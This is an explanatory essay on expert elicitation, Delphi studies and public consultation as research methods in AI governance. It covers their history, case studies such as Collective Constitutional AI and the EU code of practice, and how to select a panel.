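# Expert elicitation and Delphi studies as research methods in AI governance

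## What expert elicitation and Delphi studies are

Governments and AI companies have to decide which safety practices to require, and how much risk to put up with, before anyone has a long accident record or a settled body of standards to decide by. So researchers in AI governance often ask people who know the subject. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for doing this: the organisers choose a group of people with relevant knowledge, put the same questions to all of them and turn their judgements, often probabilities, into a result. The group is the panel, and each member is a panellist. (Asking the public, or the people whom a technology affects, goes by the name of community consultation.)

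Some questions can only be answered with expert judgement. Typical examples from *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) are how likely a ransomware attack on a regional hospital is to succeed and how much AI tools raise the success rate of a phishing campaign. Nobody can run a controlled experiment on real criminals. A company that has to choose its safeguards this year will therefore rely on somebody's judgement, and a written procedure at least lets outsiders see whose judgement it was and how it was used in the decision.

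Dalkey worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the Air Force. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) complained that policy analysts did calculations with whatever good data they had and left the rest to a vague last step of "interpretation". He proposed sorting the inputs to a decision by how much evidence supports them. Knowledge has a great deal of evidence, speculation has almost none, and opinion is the broad middle, where people have some basis for a belief but not enough to call it knowledge. Dalkey thought expert panels could help with opinion, but he doubted that refining speculation would help a decision-maker much. Many questions about AI fall near the border between opinion and speculation.

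### Five forms

The simplest form is a single-round survey. The organisers send out a questionnaire, each panellist fills it in alone, and the organisers tally the answers. Panellists don't see each other's answers, so they can't be swayed by them, and a busy person can finish in one sitting. However, panellists who misread a question, or who lack a fact that a colleague has, never find out.

A Delphi study is an expert survey in several rounds, in which panellists answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. The classic version aims for agreement. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wrote in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* that RAND devised it to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a typical three-round study takes three to four months, including preparation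 and analysis, which is a long time in a field where new models appear every few weeks.

A policy Delphi keeps the rounds and the anonymity but does not seek agreement. Its organisers want to collect every serious position, along with the main arguments for and against each. Murray Turoff described the method in *The Delphi Method* (1975), which he edited with Harold Linstone. He saw it as preparation for a committee. Ten to fifty people answer the questionnaires, and a small working group then writes the policy, knowing where the respondents disagree and why. He also wanted the questionnaires to reveal the source of a disagreement. Two people may rate an option differently because they are unsure what it would do, or because it would help one of them and hurt the other. More information may settle doubts about consequences but does little to resolve a clash of interests.

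The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets panellists talk to one another. As Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe it in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, each panellist first studies the questions and gives a private estimate. The organisers show everyone how the estimates compare. A facilitator then leads a discussion in which panellists share evidence, cross-examine one another's reasoning and find out whether they all read the question the same way. Nobody tries to bring them to agreement. Each panellist gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these with a mathematical rule. The protocol grew out of requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions.

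In a forecasting tournament, individuals or teams answer the same questions about future events, and the organisers score the answers once the outcomes are known. IDEA was tested in a tournament that the research agency of the US intelligence services began in 2011. Scoring gives a tournament a check on accuracy that a Delphi study usually lacks, but it limits the questions to those whose answers anyone will be able to look up by a certain date. This rules out questions such as "Should AI companies publish their safety tests?" A question about whether a catastrophe will happen by 2060 is allowed in principle, but the organisers might have to wait until then to score it.

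These labels are used loosely. Hemming and colleagues describe part of IDEA as a modified Delphi procedure. Linstone and Turoff declined to open their book with a strict definition of Delphi because they thought at least one contribution to the book would probably violate it. To know how a particular study was run, a reader has to check how many rounds it had, what panellists saw between rounds and whether they spoke to each other.

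### How Delphi arose

RAND had been studying ways to combine experts' opinions since its early days. In 1953, by Dalkey's account, he and his colleague Olaf Helmer added the rounds and the controlled feedback. The Air Force paid for the work. According to Linstone and Turoff, panellists in the first study had to take the point of view of a Soviet planner, pick the best American industrial targets and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut US munitions output by a given amount. The heise online article *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* lists seven panellists: four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and after further questionnaires the range narrowed to between 167 and 360.

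The ratio of the highest answer to the lowest fell from 100 to a little over 2. Nobody ever had occasion to learn whether the narrower range contained the right number, and the method has had the same difficulty ever since.

The original reason for asking experts still applies. Linstone and Turoff point out that the alternative in the early 1950s was to collect an enormous amount of data and run computer models almost too large for the machines of the time, and that guesses about Soviet intelligence and policy would still have dominated the output. Someone who models the misuse of AI today is in a similar position, because several of the most important numbers will depend on someone's judgment however elaborate the model is.

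The bombing study remained secret for about a decade. A 1964 RAND paper by T. J. Gordon and Helmer made Delphi popular outside defence. It looked ten to fifty years ahead at six topics, including automation, population control and the prevention of war. Panellists suggested possible developments and then estimated the year by which each had a 50 per cent chance of having occurred. Surveys about when advanced AI will arrive still use much the same question. By 1969 Dalkey's "crude guess" was that well over a hundred Delphi studies were recent, current or planned, and he complained that the name was misleading because little about the procedure is oracular. RAND also published the harshest early criticism, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

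### The four working parts

Delphi is a response to the faults of committees. Dalkey named three of these: dominant individuals sway the group, much of the talk has little to do with the problem, and people bend to the majority. The procedure sets four parts against them: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical summary of the group. (Dalkey himself counted three, because he treated the rounds and the feedback as one.)

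Panellists answer a questionnaire separately, and the organisers, as Dalkey explained in *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968), pass opinions on to the group without names. The organisers may well know who wrote what. Anonymity keeps the group from following whoever talks most or ranks highest. Dalkey saw very little correlation between how hard people press a point and how much they know. Turoff's list of committee problems includes the difficulty of publicly contradicting someone in a higher position and the fear of raising an idea that turns out to be idiotic. Deference is a concern for panels on AI, which could easily include a junior researcher, her former professor and an official whose agency funds them both.

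Repeated rounds make it easier for people to change their minds. Turoff also notes that committee members hate to abandon a position they have taken in public. On a second anonymous questionnaire, a panellist can change an answer without anyone noticing. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires that centres on the interquartile range, the band that holds the middle half of the answers. The organisers invited anyone whose answer fell outside that band to defend or reconsider it.

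Controlled feedback is the summary of the panel's answers that panellists see between rounds. In RAND's experiments it was mostly the median (the middle answer when all are ranked) and the two quartiles, which bound the middle half of the answers. Other studies add the panellists' reasons. The summary replaces open discussion and cuts out what Dalkey called noise, which is talk that sounds relevant but serves the interests of a speaker or the group. It also gives a lot of power to whoever writes it. Linstone and Turoff's list of common reasons for failure includes organisers who impose their own view of the problem on the panel, summarise badly, or ignore disagreement until the dissenters drop out and leave an artificial consensus.

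The group's answer is a statistical summary, commonly the median of the final round, so panellists never have to negotiate a joint statement. Dalkey argued that this lets every panellist's opinion count towards the result and reduces the pressure to conform, because a wide spread of answers can remain at the end.

The median is also guaranteed to be at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers are. If the truth is above the median, every answer at or below the median is at least as far from the truth as the median is, and those answers make up at least half of the total. The same argument applies in reverse if the truth is below the median. Dalkey himself said this guarantee is weak. If all the panellists share a mistaken assumption, the median will reflect it.

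These parts of the method conflict somewhat. Anonymity and the calculated result protect dissenters, but the feedback shows them how far they are from everyone else, and in Helmer's version they must then justify the difference or change their answers. Answers usually converge from round to round. That might be because panellists learned something or because the outliers got tired of explaining themselves, and the spread narrows in both cases. Dalkey saw the problem, and in 1968 he began a series of experiments on questions with known answers to find out whether groups moved towards the truth as they converged.

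### Elicitation outside AI

Other fields have relied on expert panels for decades. Medical researchers use Delphi studies to write clinical guidelines. Hemming and colleagues mention expert judgements about threatened species, fisheries and melting ice sheets, and they note that both the Red List of endangered species and the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change draw on such judgements.

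Nuclear safety is the field most similar to AI risk, because severe reactor accidents are too rare to count plant by plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), better known as NUREG-1150, assessed five American plants. It estimated, among other things, how often accidents would damage a reactor's core and how the containment would perform. The commission's staff consulted experts on the issues it expected to contribute most to the risk, according to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150*, an account of the process. This let the staff include what engineers had learned since the commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and work out how uncertain the final figures were, which the 1975 study had not done comprehensively.

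The designers of the NUREG-1150 method set out principles in response to criticism of earlier uses of expert opinion. According to *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989), these include choosing experts to promote a diversity of opinion, eliciting probabilities with the best available methods, training the experts beforehand to resist common biases, and documenting everything clearly. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also has a manual, *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*.

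The parallel with AI is limited. A reactor is a known machine, and its engineers have failure data for many of the pumps and valves, so expert opinion fills gaps in a model that is otherwise fairly well supported. Someone modeling an AI-enabled attack has far less data and established knowledge to start from.

### Two kinds of answer

One of the two usual answer formats is an agreement scale, which many papers call a Likert scale. Panellists rate how far they accept a statement, usually on five points from strongly disagree to strongly agree. The scale suits questions about what ought to happen, such as whether AI companies should let outsiders test a model before release. Organisers tend to report the share of the panel that chose each point.

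Such answers are quick to give but hard to interpret, because nobody can say how large the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" is, or whether two panellists mean the same thing by it. Turoff tried to fix this by describing every point on his rating scales. An "important" item, for example, is relevant to the issue but has second-order priority and doesn't have to be fully resolved. He also left out the neutral midpoint, since a neutral answer gives organisers very little to work with in a policy debate, though panellists could always choose "no judgment".

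The other kind of answer is a probability. For a single event, one number is enough. For a quantity, the panellist can give a probability distribution, which shows how likely she thinks different values are. In practice, she describes it with a few percentiles. Suppose the organisers ask how many hospitals in a country will have to close for a day next year because of ransomware, and a panellist gives 4, 10 and 40 as her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the number will be below 4, a 5% chance that it will be above 40, and an equal chance that it will be above or below 10. The wide gap between 10 and 40 reflects her worry about a very bad year, which a single estimate of 10 would leave out.

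Hemming and colleagues warn that many experts find percentiles awkward. In IDEA, panellists therefore estimate a quantity by giving its lowest plausible value, its highest, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies between the two extremes. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things turn out that way. If a well-calibrated panellist says 70 per cent on ten similar questions, the truth should fall inside her range about seven times. To turn the four numbers into a distribution, an analyst has to assume its shape and decide whether the best guess stands for a mean, a median or a mode.

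Researchers disagree about whether elicitation should cover both factual questions and value judgements. Hemming and colleagues want structured elicitation to address scientific questions, answered with probabilities and quantities, and to exclude value judgements. Dalkey left open whether facts and values differ in any basic way, but he found value judgements much vaguer in practice. Work on AI governance uses the term "expert elicitation" broadly, and its questions often mix facts and values. For example, experts who rate their agreement that a company should run a certain safety test are judging, in a single rating, both whether the test catches anything and how much risk a company may impose on other people.

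AI researchers have tried most of these forms. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, surveyed experts on what AI labs should do. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran a large Delphi study on AI risks with the University of Queensland. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, collected estimates from experts and from language models to fill in a model of cyber risk. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, ran a policy Delphi on Europe.

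| Study | Year | Panel | Form and rounds | What the organisers asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI survey | 2023 | 51 experts | Survey, one round | 50 practices for AI labs |
| European policy Delphi | Run in 2024, published December 2025 | 29 experts | Policy Delphi, two rounds | The future of AI governance in Europe |
| SaferAI study | Published December 2025 | Experts, with further estimates from language models | Elicitation for a risk model | Quantities in a model of AI-enabled cyber risk |
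| MIT Delphi study | Run in late 2025, published June 2026 | 272 experts | Delphi, three rounds | 24 AI risks |

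## Deciding whether to ask experts, the public or affected communities

The participants in all four studies in the table were experts. Only some questions about AI call for experts, so organisers should examine their questions carefully before deciding whom to invite.

### Three kinds of question

Some questions are about facts, including facts about the future, such as whether AI will leave the United States with fewer truck drivers by the mid-2040s. People who understand self-driving systems, the haulage business or forecasting have an advantage in answering this question, and so do truck drivers, who know how much of their job happens away from the wheel. The organisers can check who was right by counting the drivers in 2045.

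Other questions call for a technical judgement about what works, such as whether independent audits of a model before its release would make a disaster less likely. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports that 62 to 87 per cent of a group of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that such audits would be effective, and 98 per cent thought them technically feasible. Judging this well requires knowing how auditors test models and what they tend to miss, so a poll of the public would mostly measure how reassuring people find the idea of an audit.

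Other judgements are about what is acceptable or fair, such as how large a risk of a major cyberattack a company may impose on people who never use its product so that its customers can have a better coding assistant. A security engineer can estimate the risk, but her training doesn't settle how much of it a hospital patient should have to bear. On that question, the patient's view counts for at least as much as hers.

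Turoff distinguishes doubts about consequences from conflicting interests, which gives a rough test for value judgements. A judgement is about values if people would still dispute it after agreeing on the facts and on what each safeguard would do.

A single survey item can combine a forecast, a technical judgement and a value judgement. Take the statement "labs should not release unsafe models as open source". Open source here means that the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download and alter the model and the company can't take it back. To rate the statement, a panellist has to forecast who would misuse the model and how often, judge whether its safeguards would still work once anyone could alter it, weigh the likely harm against what researchers and small firms would lose without access, and decide what counts as "unsafe". Someone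 who thinks every model so far has been safe enough to publish can strongly agree with the statement, and so can someone who wants to ban open release altogether. The organisers would count their answers as a consensus even though the two disagree about which models should be released.

### The European policy Delphi

One partial remedy is to have panellists rate probability and desirability separately, so that forecasts aren't mixed with value judgements. Demos Helsinki did this in its policy Delphi on AI governance in Europe, which Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) describe in detail in *Governing rapid technological change*. One statement was that safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on ever larger and more capable models, including open-source ones, in the next few years. On scales from 1 to 5, the panel's mean ratings were 2.68 for probability and 3.33 for desirability.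 But the statement covers open and closed models together, so the 3.33 doesn't show what the panel thought of open source itself.

The researchers tested their questions on a roundtable of experts in Brussels in October 2023. In April 2024 they emailed 203 people in universities, think tanks, industry, the European Commission and the European Parliament, all with a record of work on digital and AI policy. Twenty-two people answered the first questionnaire, which had 18 items. Nineteen answered the second, which had 12 items and opened three weeks after the first closed. Twelve people answered both, so the panel had 29 members: ten from NGOs and think tanks, nine academics, seven policymakers and three people from industry.

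About one in nine first-round invitations received a response. People who fill in a long questionnaire about AI regulation probably care more about the subject than those who ignore the invitation. Only one member of the second-round panel worked in industry, and 80 per cent of the panel disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that a more balanced panel might have shown less faith in formal regulation.

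A policy Delphi does not usually aim for agreement, and the researchers had two further reasons not to seek it. Policy questions of this sort have no single correct answer, and AI is changing quickly. They departed further from a consensus-seeking design than most Delphi organisers would. The second questionnaire referred to the first round's findings only in general terms, and it asked new questions about concrete policies instead of inviting panellists to revise their answers. Opening it to people who had missed the first round brought in more views, but the study could not show who changes their mind after reading the other side's arguments. The result was closer to two linked surveys than to the procedure Turoff had in mind. The researchers still checked each item for consensus, and they found more agreement, or at least neutrality, than they had expected.

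They call their main finding a desirability-probability gap. The panel thought several outcomes it wanted were unlikely, and it expected one that it considered very undesirable.

| Statement (shortened) | Mean probability | Mean desirability |
|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up | 4.18 | 1.67 |
| Robust instruments of global AI governance will exist by 2030 | 2.91 | 4.38 |
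| The EU will set up new forms of participation, such as citizen panels | 2.82 | 4.14 |
| The European AI Office will become a powerful enforcement agency within five years | 3.23 | 3.91 |

Citizen participation has one of the widest gaps. The panel also ranked it last of five priorities for AI governance, and Ojanen and colleagues suggest that experts who have to choose prefer technical measures, perhaps because those look more feasible. The ranking is weak evidence for this, because total scores ran only from 59 for the top priority to 66 for citizen participation (lower scores meant higher ranks), and several respondents complained that the ranking questions were hard to answer. In another item, 45 per cent of the same panel chose the lack of instruments for participation as one of the three most important gaps in the EU's approach. Only the concentration of power in US companies drew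 more votes.

The numbers make more sense in light of one respondent's comment that participation is important, but that it is more important to define the governance mechanisms it would feed into. Other panels have been less enthusiastic about participation. Ojanen and colleagues cite a 2023 Delphi study by Stahl and others in which citizens' juries were among the least popular ways of governing AI. In both studies, experts judged how much say other people should have, which is a question about fairness.

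### The same questions to experts and the public

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared the answers of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 AI experts, all collected in the second half of 2024 (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). Pew recruits its public panel by random sampling of home addresses. It found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and it warns that the expert results represent only those who replied.

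| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| I want more control over how AI is used in my life | 57% | 55% |
| I worry more about too little government regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |

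Experts and the public do not simply agree on values and differ over facts, or the reverse. They agree closely on the two items about control and regulation. Their disagreement about truck drivers is a difference in forecasts, and there it would be sensible to give the experts more weight. But whether AI will have a "positive effect" on the country is partly a forecast and partly a view of what is good for a country. The question about personal benefit concerns each respondent's own prospects, so a machine-learning researcher who expects to gain and a call-centre worker who expects to lose may both be right, and neither can answer for the other.

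The experts' views also differed by gender and workplace. Sixty-three per cent of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36 per cent of the women. Sixty per cent of university experts had little or no confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those in companies. An organiser who uses an expert panel as a stand-in for the public will therefore get different answers depending on which experts she recruits.

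### What consultation adds: three cases

Experts can guess what other people would accept, but only those people can confirm it, and they may also raise issues that the experts had not thought to put on the questionnaire. The best-documented case in AI is Collective Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project. Constitutional AI trains a language model to follow a written list of principles, called its constitution. Anthropic's staff had written the existing constitution from sources that included the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic presents the project as an experiment in how democratic processes might influence AI development.

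In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, to vote on one another's proposed rules through Polis, an online platform for large-scale deliberation. The researchers supplied 21 example statements at the start, and participants could add their own after casting 30 votes. Participants cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive submissions, which left 275 statements.

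The researchers then had to choose among the statements without letting the majority override smaller groups. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the chance that a random member of each group would agree and multiplied the two figures. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If 95 per cent of a large group and 40 per cent of a small one agree, the score is only 0.38, even though most participants support the statement. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, just above the score in the first example.

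The two constitutions shared roughly half their concepts. The public's version emphasised objectivity and access for people with disabilities more, and was more likely than Anthropic's to require good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics. Human raters slightly favoured the model with Anthropic's constitution on harmlessness, but the difference was only just statistically significant.

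The public changed the rules, and the model's behaviour changed somewhat. It is harder to say whether the model obeyed those rules, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this. *C3AI* (2025) noted that it was still an open question how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle. The participants also had no say over what the model should do when two principles conflict, and resolving such conflicts is most of the decision in hard cases.

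There is also a political objection. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process is a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants choose would govern everyone. The scoring method partly answers this, since neither opinion group can simply outvote the other, but it does little for a minority that is scattered across both groups or too small for the software to detect as a group. The survey company's tracking tools also didn't let the researchers balance the sample by race.

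Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* describes how the organisation brought members of the public from across England together for a week in November 2023, around the time of the UK government's AI Safety Summit. The Mozilla Foundation and others supported the event. Panel members questioned experts, went to events at the AI Fringe (a programme of public talks held alongside the summit), followed summit news and discussed their own experience. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) reports that their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI. Panel members could ask questions and change their minds before they answered, which an online vote hardly allows.

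Judging by the organisers' own newsletters, the panel had little effect on policy. Two weeks after it ended, Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023) mentioned one outside reference to it, in a write-up of an event about AI and climate change, and asked readers to send in others. By February 2024, Connected by Data (2024) listed a policy briefing, two members speaking at an industry conference and a share in a combined report. These helped the panel to be heard, but none was a change to a decision.

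A later citizens' panel seems to have had more effect because it advised people who had agreed to listen. The panel advised Connected by Data's research programme *Public Voices in AI*, and its convener writes on the programme's page that the panel brought about tangible improvements. This is the convener's own assessment, and changing a research programme is a much smaller request than changing a government's policy.

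Larger panels are still starting up. *Beyond Digital ID* (Purser, 2026) describes a panel of about 120 people, chosen by lottery to mirror the UK population, who spent weekends and evenings in June 2026 discussing a national digital ID. The panel hadn't finished its recommendations when Purser wrote. Although it wasn't about AI, a citizens' panel on AI could use the same design.

### The case against consultation

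Consultation takes time and money, and the cheaper methods are shallower. An online vote can reach a thousand people quickly, but they get little chance to learn about the issue before they answer. A panel that meets for a week gives them that chance, but someone has to pay for the rooms, the experts and the members' time. Huang and colleagues recommend more education and a longer deliberation phase in communities with little experience of AI, both of which add to the cost.

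Technical questions are a bigger obstacle. In their pilot, Huang and colleagues had trouble with the data even after trying to teach participants about the subject, so in the main study they screened out anyone who had never heard or talked about generative AI. This probably made the answers more useful, but it also excluded people who may later be affected by a system they know nothing about. Some participants proposed rules that the method couldn't implement, such as that the AI should report illegal activity, and the researchers removed these. In the Pew survey, a third of the public weren't sure whether AI would help or harm them. Requiring an estimate from these people would add noise to the results.

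The most serious complaint about public consultation is that nobody has to act on the result. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* cites a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60 per cent of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. The Edinburgh report proposes a permanent, properly funded assembly, which would solve the problem of one-off events but could still be ignored. Panellists in the European policy Delphi worried about tokenism for the same reason. A company or ministry that consults people and then does what it had already planned may lose goodwill and end up worse off than if it had never asked.

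None of this gives experts special authority over what is fair. The objections about cost and influence also apply to expert panels, whose reports governments can ignore just as easily. The objections do have force on technical questions, but the public doesn't need to answer those.

### What the EU's code of practice asks for

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice gives these companies one way to comply. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an unofficial online copy of the relevant part. Measure 3.1 commits companies that sign the code to gather information about each risk, and it lists eight example methods. One is "expert interviews and/or panels". Another is "lay interviews, surveys, community consultations, or other participatory research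 methods", which might for instance look into the effects on vulnerable groups.

The code lists both without requiring either. A company could sign it, rely on literature reviews and incident databases, and still comply with that measure as worded.

Where consultation falls in the process matters as much as the wording. Under Commitment 3, a company gathers information and estimates how probable and how severe each harm is. Under Commitment 4, it decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it sets itself. It has to describe whether, and by what process, input from governments and other outsiders influences its decision to go ahead, but it doesn't have to seek any. The company may therefore treat the affected public as a source of facts about harm while making the value judgement itself.

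ALLAI, a civil-society organisation that took part in drafting the code, argues in *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that commercial companies should have no power to decide which systemic risks are acceptable. It also holds that no systemic risk is acceptable, which is much harder to defend. Every advanced model carries some probability of serious harm, so a regulator who refused to name a tolerable level would have to ban them all or choose a level without saying so. But someone can reject this second claim and still think that a public body should decide which risks are acceptable.

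### A short rule, and mixed designs

In most studies, researchers should split the question until each part is a forecast, a technical judgement or a value judgement. They should put forecasts to people with relevant knowledge or a good forecasting record, and value judgements to the public. Technical judgements should go to people who know the systems, including some who know the places where the systems will run. If the burden would fall mainly on one group, researchers should consult that group directly, because a national sample of 1,000 will contain only about ten members of a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population. Before consulting anyone on values, they should find out who will act on the answer, and tell the participants if nobody has promised to.

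Most real questions have parts of more than one kind, so many good studies will need both experts and the public. If the public goes first, it can say which harms it cares about most, and the experts can then estimate those. If the experts go first, the public can judge actual figures instead of vague fears. The People's Panel worked the second way, on a small scale, by letting its members question experts before they made recommendations. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes combining public will with expert intelligence to decide how language models should behave. Researchers can also include members of the public as advisers on an expert project. One speaker in the University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people’s experiences and opinions* credits a people's panel with greatly improving an evidence review on AI.

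The EU's code itself came from a very large mixed design. According to the European Commission, thirteen independent experts led the drafting from July 2024. More than 1,400 people took part, and the drafters worked through three rounds of consultation, over 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops. ALLAI complains that the last stage undid much of this, because a few open rounds gave way to several closed workshops with the companies the code would cover, and the final text relies heavily on what those companies were already doing.

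ALLAI is an interested party, and its own account shows that the consultation had some effect. Earlier drafts had treated risks to fundamental rights as secondary. After ALLAI and others objected, the final text treated them equally with other risks, but it still let companies decide which risks are acceptable. Organisers who combine experts, companies and the public should therefore decide in advance who will take part in the final drafting, and publish the changes made at that stage.

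## Choosing the panel

Once organisers know which questions need experts, they define expertise, turn the definition into entry criteria, build a list of candidates and recruit from it. Afterwards they record who declined and report who took part. The MIT Delphi study is a good example of this process because its organisers published their entry rules, recruitment channels and a breakdown of the panel.

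### Definition and entry criteria

A definition of expertise describes the kind of knowledge that matters, and entry criteria are used to decide whether a particular person qualifies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defined experts as people with "substantial knowledge, professional experience, or research contributions" on identifying, assessing or addressing harms from AI. Candidates could qualify with at least two years in a relevant role, for instance at an AI lab, safety organisation, government AI agency or think tank, or in a university post focused on AI risk. They could also qualify with at least three substantive research contributions, which could be peer-reviewed papers, policy documents or widely read preprints. Candidates answered screening questions at the start of the survey, so entry depended largely on what they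 reported about themselves.

Of the 272 people on the panel, 269 passed the work test, 231 passed the research test and 228 passed both. Only three people got in on research alone, so the panel would have been almost the same without that route.

Rules like these are easy to state and defend, but they favour people whose job descriptions mention AI. The 24 risks in the study included fraud, unemployment and environmental harm. A bank's fraud investigator or an electricity grid planner knows a lot about one of those risks, but might fail both tests. Organisers who cover several subjects could set separate criteria for each, which takes more work but probably brings in better knowledge of the less technical risks.

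Researchers also have to decide how strict to make the criteria for joining the panel. Requiring ten years' experience would shrink the pool in such a young field and leave mostly senior people, which would be worthwhile only if senior people gave better answers.

### Status and accuracy

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether experts' status predicts their performance. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, each with 13 to 25 people from fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology. The 123 participants ranged from relative novices to people with 50 years' experience. After brief introductions, participants privately rated how well each person, including themselves, would do on the coming test, from 0 to 10. They then answered five to ten factual questions, discussed the answers and answered again. The organisers already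 knew the true values, partly from unpublished experiments.

The participants largely agreed about who the experts were. The scores they gave themselves had a correlation of 0.85 with the scores their colleagues gave them. The colleagues' scores rose with years of experience but were a poor guide to accuracy. After discussion, the six correlations between these scores and accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.47, and none was statistically significant. The group's average answer did about as well as the most highly regarded participant, or better.

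These workshops were too small to rule out a link between status and accuracy. In a group of 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so a modest relationship could easily be missed. Five of the six correlations were above zero, one of them only just. Their simple average is about 0.2, which would mean that status accounts for less than 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy, too little to help an organiser choose between two qualified people.

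The results also don't support replacing experts with amateurs. Everyone invited had some relevant training, and Burgman and colleagues accept that experts are usually more accurate than lay people on facts within their own field. Experience helps most when people soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Nobody who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe has had that kind of practice, so a long career is weaker evidence of skill at this task than it is in meteorology.

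Later work is mixed on whether credentials predict good judgement. Participants in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* judged whether published research findings would replicate. The researchers detected no link between accuracy and education, publications or experience, but scores on a numeracy test correlated moderately with accuracy. By contrast, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a trial with questions about the Great Barrier Reef, found some evidence that the 54 people with at least one publication or technical report were better calibrated than the 22 with none. Seeking out famous experts will probably do little for accuracy. A sensible policy is to ask for some relevant work, recruit widely among the people who have it, and give panellists practice with probabilities if the questions require them.

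### Finding people

Researchers cannot draw a random sample of AI risk experts because no register of them exists. Nearly every expert study, including the GovAI survey, therefore uses a purposive sample, a group that the researchers pick for its knowledge. The danger is that organisers pick people they have heard of. Organisers from computer science departments, for example, may list plenty of machine-learning researchers and no trade unionists.

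Snowball sampling extends the list by asking panellists to nominate colleagues. It reaches people the organisers don't know, and a personal recommendation may persuade someone who ignores strangers' emails. But people tend to nominate those they work with and often agree with, so if the initial list has no labour economists, the nominations probably won't add many.

With self-nomination, the organisers publish a form and anyone who thinks they qualify can apply. This opens the study to people outside existing networks, including in countries where the organisers know nobody. It also attracts people with strong feelings about the subject, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for AI risk surveys may be more worried than other experts.

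The MIT organisers combined these methods. They emailed people from a database they had compiled from conference attendees, authors and referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. They also published a self-nomination form and approached people through professional networks. Using several channels makes it less likely that one channel's bias will dominate, and organisers who record how each panellist was recruited can check whether the volunteers' answers differ from everyone else's.

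The reef trial is a small test of whether the recruitment route matters. Its 76 participants came through advertisements, conferences, recommendations, professional networks and the project itself, and the researchers found no clear difference in performance between people recruited by different routes. However, only seven people had answered an advertisement, far too few to rule out a difference. The trial also used factual questions about a reef, so it can't show whether volunteers are more alarmed than other experts about a risk whose size nobody can look up.

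### Recording who declined

In the MIT study's email and nomination channels, the organisers invited 826 people, and 163 of them (20 per cent) completed the survey. If the other 663 stayed away for reasons connected with the questions, the survey's average could be far from the average for everyone invited. For example, if respondents put the chance of some catastrophe at 20 per cent on average and the others would have said 5 per cent, the average for everyone invited would be 8 per cent (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5).

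These numbers are invented, but organisers can easily check for such a gap. They already know the employer and country of most people they invite, so they can compare those details between people who answered and people who did not. They can also send those who did not answer a single question that takes ten seconds, such as how worried they are about AI.

Neither check works for a public form, because nobody knows how many suitable people saw it and didn't respond. Saeri and colleagues could track response rates only for the two channels in which they sent invitations. Subtracting the 163 from those channels from the 272 panellists would give the number who came in through the other two only if both figures counted people at the same stage. They may not, since 214 of the 272 finished all three rounds.

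### Reporting who took part

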